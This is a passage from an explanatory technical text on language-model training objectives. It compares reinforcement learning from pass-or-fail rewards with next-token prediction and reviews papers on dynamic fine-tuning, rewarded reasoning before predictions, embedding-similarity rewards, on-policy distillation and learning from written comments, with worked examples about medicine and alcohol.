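At a pass rate of 0.1%, a success carries a lot of information, about 10 bits, but it happens on average only once in a thousand attempts. Training at low pass rates therefore alternates between long stretches with no signal and sudden large updates, which makes it unstable as well as slow.

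Pretraining and midtraining prevent this by raising the pass rate before training with rewards begins. In Chaudhry's experiment, the base model could solve 98% of 100 test problems given 64 attempts at each. After GRPO, the figure was about 96%, a difference that could be due to chance. GRPO made occasional successes reliable but did not detectably increase the number of problems the model could solve.

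Demonstrations can help when rewards do not. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built a set of artificial tasks, graded with partial credit, in which a model diagnoses failures in the training of language models. From a starting score of 0.311 on the hard tasks, their model reached 0.785 after fine-tuning on 1,200 correct demonstrations, but only 0.314 after 15 steps of reward-based training (GRPO). Fifteen steps is a short run, so the result doesn't rule out that rewards could have worked. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of unsolved problems, lists as an open question when pass-or-fail rewards are enough and when a model needs richer supervision.

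Rewards also added little after the demonstrations. In a longer run of 60 steps, GRPO improved the fine-tuned model by 0.22 points on tasks like those in training, which was within the margin of error, and by 0.33 points on less familiar ones. Sagtani and Garg found that most of the remaining mistakes were the same in every sample, so the attempts rarely included a better answer to reward.

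## Objectives that combine prediction and reward

Reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 or 1 closely resembles next-token prediction on the answers that scored 1. Conversely, next-token prediction is reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. Researchers have tried changing that reward and also rewarding a model for reasoning before it predicts. Some of these methods add new evidence of what people want, while others only help the model learn more from the same documents.

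### Next-token prediction as a guessing game

Treat each position in a text as a game with one move. The model samples token i with probability pᵢ and receives a reward rᵢ, so the average policy gradient update is the sum of pᵢrᵢ∇log pᵢ over all tokens. Ordinary training on the true token c makes the update ∇log p_c. Multiplying and dividing by p_c turns the second into the first:

$$\nabla\log p_c=p_c\cdot\frac{1}{p_c}\,\nabla\log p_c$$

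$$\phantom{\nabla\log p_c}=\sum_i p_i\,r_i\,\nabla\log p_i,\qquad r_c=\frac{1}{p_c},\quad r_i=0\ \text{for every other token}$$

The true token therefore receives a reward of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives it, and every other token receives nothing. At a probability of 0.01, the model would guess the true token once in 100 tries and receive 100 for it. At 0.5, it would guess it every other time and receive 2. The average reward is 1 in both cases. The model also doesn't have to guess correctly during training, since the text supplies the true token and the program can compute the average exactly. This is why prediction still works at pass rates where the model would almost never receive an ordinary reward.

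Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, give this derivation and then alter the reward for the true token:

$$r_c=\left(\frac{1}{p_c}\right)^{(1-p_c)^{\beta}}$$

With β = 0 this is ordinary prediction. A negative β raises the reward and a positive one lowers it, mostly for words of middling probability. Of the two values tested, β = −0.25 increases the push on the correct word by at most 14%, and β = 0.5 reduces it by at most 19%. With either value, the model no longer ends up calibrated. For example, if one word follows a phrase half the time and fifty others share the rest equally, ordinary training settles at a probability of 0.5 for the common word, β = −0.25 at about 0.53, and β = 0.5 at about 0.45.

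The purpose was to find out which kind of base model gains most from later reinforcement learning. One might expect flatter probabilities to help, because the model would try more varied answers. The team trained models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of general text and 100 billion tokens of midtraining text, followed by 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. These are the final average accuracies on six mathematics test sets (the two larger models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which is why the middle one scores so low):

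| Reward in base training | 4B | 10B | 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.5 | 14.4 | 34.8 |
| β = −0.25 (sharper predictions) | 21.3 | 16.2 | 36.1 |
| β = 0.5 (flatter predictions) | 21.4 | 14.5 | 32.4 |

*Diversity or Precision?* concludes that sharper predictions consistently give the better start. The effect may be real, but it is small and appears only in the two larger models. At 4 billion parameters, sharpening predictions and making the opposite change gave equal results, both slightly ahead of ordinary training. The detailed results for the 20-billion-parameter model with sharper predictions contain a row identical to one for the 10-billion-parameter model, and the individual scores don't match the printed average.

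The team also tried rewards for tokens that were not in the text. In one version, any token outside the model's 100 most likely received −0.1. In another, wrong tokens among the 100 most likely received +0.1, to stop the model from ruling out plausible alternatives. At 4 billion parameters, both versions scored within 0.2 points of the models in the table that had an altered reward. All these rewards depend only on the document and the model's own probabilities, so none of them adds information about what people want.

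### Less weight for surprising words

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, see the 1/p as a defect of supervised fine-tuning. When a demonstration contains a word that the model finds very unlikely, the implied reward is huge, and they argue that training then overfits to a few odd words. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies the loss at each token by p. The training program treats this factor as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the reward for every true token becomes 1, and the update simplifies:

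$$p_c\,\nabla\log p_c=\nabla p_c$$

Ordinary training raises the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, and dynamic fine-tuning raises the sum of the probabilities themselves. (In principle the factor should be the probability of the whole answer. For 500 tokens at 0.9 each that would be about 10⁻²³, so the method works token by token.) The push on the correct word's score changes from 1 − p to p(1 − p):

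| Probability of the correct word | Ordinary push | Push in dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

A word at 0.01 now counts as little as a word at 0.99. The team fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged their accuracy over five test sets:

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dynamic fine-tuning |
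|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

On some of the harder tests, ordinary fine-tuning made the models worse. On a set of Olympiad problems, the smaller Qwen model scored 15.9 before fine-tuning, 12.6 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 27.1 after dynamic fine-tuning.

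These are impressive gains for one changed line of code, but they probably don't all come from better mathematics. Dynamic fine-tuning also raises the probability of whatever answer a model already favours. If 70% of the demonstrations say "no" and 30% say "yes", the average push on "no" is p(1 − p) × (0.7 − 0.3), where p is the model's probability of "no". This stays positive until p reaches 1, so the model ends up always answering "no" instead of 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues scored answers sampled in proportion to the model's probabilities, and sharper probabilities alone can raise such scores a good deal, as the experiments with tiny updates showed. Two other results fit this explanation. The new method overtook the best result of ordinary fine-tuning within the first 10 to 20 training steps on most tests, and its lead was largest for the two Qwen models, which were already the strongest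 at mathematics.

ESLM and other methods that drop easy words differ from Wu and colleagues' loss mainly in how they treat surprising words. On easy words the two approaches hardly differ, because ordinary training already changes the model very little there. Wu and colleagues contrast their loss with focal loss, an older method from image recognition that gives more weight to badly predicted examples. A surprising word may be something the model has yet to learn, or it may be noise, or a habit of the writer's that makes no difference to the answer.

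Early in pretraining, a model has much to learn, so it makes sense to concentrate on surprising words, preferably with a filter for noise such as Rho-1's reference model. Dynamic fine-tuning makes more sense when the model can already do the task and somebody else wrote the demonstrations, so that most of the surprising words reflect differences in style. It is a poor choice for teaching new facts or behaviour, because it gives little weight to words the model finds unlikely. Suppose a model normally answers the question about alcohol straight away, and gives the opening "Which medicine is it?" a probability of 0.01. Demonstrations meant to teach that opening would push its probability up with a strength of 0.99 in ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0.0099 in dynamic fine-tuning.

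### A reward for thinking before each word

Multi-token prediction changes what the model must predict from a given hidden state. Another way to improve a hard prediction is to let the model write out its reasoning first. Documents rarely contain the thoughts that led to the next word, so the model has few examples to imitate, but training can reward the thoughts that improve the prediction.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reads the beginning of a text, reasons about what might follow and then makes a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. Two variants, one that checked only the first token and one that gave partial credit for wrong guesses, worked about equally well.

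Most words are too predictable to justify this effort. The team therefore ran the text through a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, computed the entropy of its 16 most likely next tokens at each position, and discarded positions where the entropy was low. For each remaining position, a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason wrote eight attempts of up to 8,192 tokens each, so predicting one word could take 65,536 tokens. The main run had 1,000 steps with 256 positions each, all from 4,428 competition problems and their solutions.

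The trained model's accuracy at guessing the next token compares as follows with that of its starting model. The three groups contain positions above rising thresholds of entropy, so even the "easy" ones are fairly uncertain:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reasoning | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Starting model, with reasoning | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Trained model, with reasoning | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

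The rise from 3.3 to 45.1 mostly shows that the starting model couldn't handle this unusual task. Compared with plain prediction, the gain is 3 to 4 points. Dong and colleagues also tested general knowledge on MMLU-Pro, where the score rose from 68.9 to 71.1 when both models reasoned. They write that their model beat a 32-billion-parameter model by about 22 points on this test, but the lead in their table is 14.6 points, and the larger model had to answer without reasoning.

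On 200 questions from a different collection, the starting model scored 51.2 and the trained one 56.3. A copy of the starting model that was instead trained on the same competition text by ordinary next-token prediction scored 10.7, and further reinforcement learning raised its score only to 13.0. With 200 questions, the 5-point gain could be partly luck, but the 40-point drop is too large to be explained that way. The published solutions contain none of the searching and checking that the model had learned to write, and imitating them seems to have suppressed it.

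### Paying for the improvement in prediction

A reward of 0 or 1 ignores how confident the model was. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use the gain in log-probability instead. The model writes a thought, and the program compares the probability of the true next word x after the thought with the probability from a baseline that had no thought:

$$r=\ln p_\theta(x\mid\text{context, thought})-\ln\bar p(x\mid\text{context})$$

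The baseline is a slowly updated average of the model's earlier versions. For each position, the model writes 16 thoughts, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Training does not use the ordinary loss on the document's words, so the text serves only to score the thoughts.

No probability exceeds 1, so the first logarithm is at most zero. This gives

$$r\ \le\ -\ln\bar p(x\mid\text{context})$$

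and the right-hand side is the baseline's surprisal. If "pharmacist" already has a probability of 0.99, the best thought in the world earns 0.01 nats (the unit of surprisal with natural logarithms). A distracting thought that lowers the probability to 0.5 loses 0.68. A word at 0.1 leaves room for a reward of up to 2.3. The method therefore needs no filter for easy words to keep them from dominating the training, although the model still spends computation on them.

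The reward also deals with noise, at least on average. Let q be the true frequencies of the next word, and p its probabilities after some thought. The average reward is then

$$\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{p_i}{\bar p_i}=\text{excess without the thought}-\text{excess with the thought}$$

where the excess is the part of the loss above the floor. It can't be negative, so a thought earns on average no more than what was still learnable. For a batch number that is next to nothing, however high the surprisal.

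Rewarding log-probability also keeps the model calibrated, while rewarding correct guesses does not. In the earlier example, 70% of texts answer a question with "no" and 30% with "yes". Under the 0-or-1 reward, always guessing "no" earns 0.7 on average, while guessing in proportion to the frequencies earns 0.58. Under the log-probability reward, a thought that raises the model's probability of "no" to 0.99 lowers the average reward by 0.78 nats relative to a calibrated baseline.

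Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied this to Qwen3 1.7B Base, scoring one randomly chosen word per document. They estimate that the thoughts made 170 million tokens of text as expensive as ordinary training on 6 billion. With the same collection of text throughout, the averages over mathematics and science tests were:

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.2 |
| Next-token prediction, same 170 million tokens | 35.0 |
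| Next-token prediction, same computation (6 billion tokens) | 38.0 |
| Rewarded thoughts, 170 million tokens | 43.4 |

The new method scores more than 5 points higher when computation is equal, which is the comparison that matters. It also worked on question-and-answer pairs from the web (42.1) and on academic papers (41.7), so it doesn't depend on carefully selected reasoning problems. The same team compared it with Reinforcement Pre-Training, using equal computation and the same small model. The new method averaged 42.9 and Reinforcement Pre-Training averaged 35.7.

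The lead shrank with later training in Hatamizadeh and colleagues' results, although they describe the gains as compounding. In a longer run on a billion tokens, the model with rewarded thoughts scored 36.0 and one with ordinary further training scored 30.9. After both were trained on the same demonstrations and rewards, they scored 42.5 and 39.9. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the lead over the comparison model fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. Much of the early gain in that case probably came from practice in answering test questions, which later training would have supplied anyway. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose from 54 to 79, while the score on one set of competition problems fell from 71 to 57.

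The amount of computation will be hard to reduce. When the researchers limited thoughts to 64 tokens, the small model's average dropped to 11.5, far below where it had started, and the full benefit required about 2,000 tokens. The 170-million-token run took 200 steps with 512 documents each, so only about 100,000 words served as targets, and each required as much computation as ordinary training on nearly 60,000 tokens. Treating trillions of words this way would be impractical. Token counts also understate the time needed, because a model writes text more slowly than it reads it. Neither team applied its method to a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so their results don't show how much of the advantage would remain in a larger commercial model.

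Both methods may make a model better at reasoning, but what counts as right still depends on the document's text. If the next post on the health forum is "I had three beers on it and felt fine", the thought that most helped the model predict that post gets the highest reward.

### A score from a reference answer

Demonstrations can also supply rewards. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, have the model write eight answers to each prompt and score every answer by its similarity to the demonstration. For this they use an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

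$$r=\frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}$$

Here y is the model's answer, y* is the demonstration and E is the embedding. If the demonstration is "Which medicine are you taking?", ordinary fine-tuning would penalise "Which drug are you on?" for every difference in wording, but under this reward the two should score nearly the same.

On AlpacaEval, the chat test scored by a judge model, Qwen2.5 7B scored 21.0 after fine-tuning on one set of demonstrations, 26.3 after training on the similarity reward, and 30.7 after both in turn. Results were more mixed on tests with definite answers. With another set of demonstrations, fine-tuning raised the same model's score on a programming test from 56.7 to 65.2 but lowered its score on competition mathematics from 25.0 to 20.0. Training on the similarity reward, computed with a small embedding model, left both scores almost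 unchanged, at 56.7 and 24.3. It seems to disturb existing abilities less than fine-tuning does but also to teach the model less, as expected when a model trains on its own answers.

Everything this method conveys about people's wishes comes from the demonstrations. The embedding model adds only an estimate of which other answers mean the same thing, and that estimate can be wrong where accuracy matters most. "You can drink with this medicine" and "You can't drink with this medicine" share a subject and nearly all their words, so an embedding may well place them close together. The smaller of the two embedding models in the experiments also processes only the first 512 tokens, so a dangerous sentence at the end of a long answer wouldn't affect the score.

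### A teacher's opinion of every word

A score for a whole answer leaves open which words earned it. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, reads what the student has written and gives its own probability for each token. With p for the student's probability and q for the teacher's, the reward for the token at position t is

$$r_t=\ln q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

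Suppose the student begins its reply about alcohol with "A", as in "A drink or two is fine". If the student gives this opening a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is −3.7. If the student instead opens with "Which", at 0.1 against the teacher's 0.6, the reward is +1.8. Averaged over the student's own choices, the reward is never positive, and it is zero only when the student's and teacher's probabilities match.

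This method combines two features that earlier methods kept separate. It gives a training signal at every token, as next-token prediction does, and it uses text the student wrote, so the student learns what to do after its own mistakes. The penalty also tends to fall on the words that caused the mistake. Once the student has written "A drink or two is", even a careful teacher may assign "fine" a fairly high probability, so the large penalty falls on the opening that led there.

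What the student learns about people's wishes depends on how the teacher was trained. A teacher trained on preferences or rewards, like the one in the experiment by Zhu, Alur and Kang, passes on what it learned from them, which may include a tendency to flatter or to write long answers. A teacher trained only on documents can pass on only what documents contain. In either case, nobody judges whether the student's answer is what they wanted. If the teacher and student share a base model, the teacher may also pass on traits that nobody can see in the text.

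### Turning a written comment into targets

A person who reads the student's answer could comment on it as well as score it. The comment "You should have asked which medicine it is" identifies the fault and the remedy, while a reward of zero for the same answer shows only that something was wrong. A good predictor needs about 3 bits per token for ordinary text, so the comment carries perhaps 30 bits, compared with at most one for the reward.

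The difficulty is that gradient descent needs numbers. Simply adding the comment to the training documents would teach the model to write comments. But a model that follows instructions can serve as its own teacher if it sees the comment. The training program shows it the question together with the comment f, and records the probability it now gives to each token of the original answer. Then it trains the model without the comment to move towards those probabilities. The reward has the same form as in distillation:

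$$r_t=\ln p(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})-\ln p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the comment lowers the probability of the opening "A" from 0.4 to 0.05, that token gets a reward of −2.1. Words unrelated to the comment keep roughly their old probabilities and get rewards near zero. This turns one sentence about the whole answer into a separate target for each word, without anyone having to mark the words. The program can also use all the probabilities at the first position, so "Which" becomes more likely even though the student never wrote it. Ordinary rewards can't do this because they can only strengthen answers that the model already produces.

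This is the reverse of inoculation prompting, because developers want the model to behave as though it had read the comment when it hasn't.

This method can give the model more information about what people want than the others in this section, because someone has looked at the particular answer and written down what was wrong with it. This is true only if the comment comes from a person or reflects a person's judgement. An error message is useful in the same way, but it shows why the code failed, not whether anyone wanted the code. The method also depends on the model understanding the comment. If "be more careful" changes the model's probabilities in a way the writer didn't intend, training makes the misunderstanding permanent. A comment about one answer may also not apply to the next. "You should have asked which medicine it is" is bad advice when the person has already named the medicine,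 but a model that has learned the comment without the reason for it will ask anyway.
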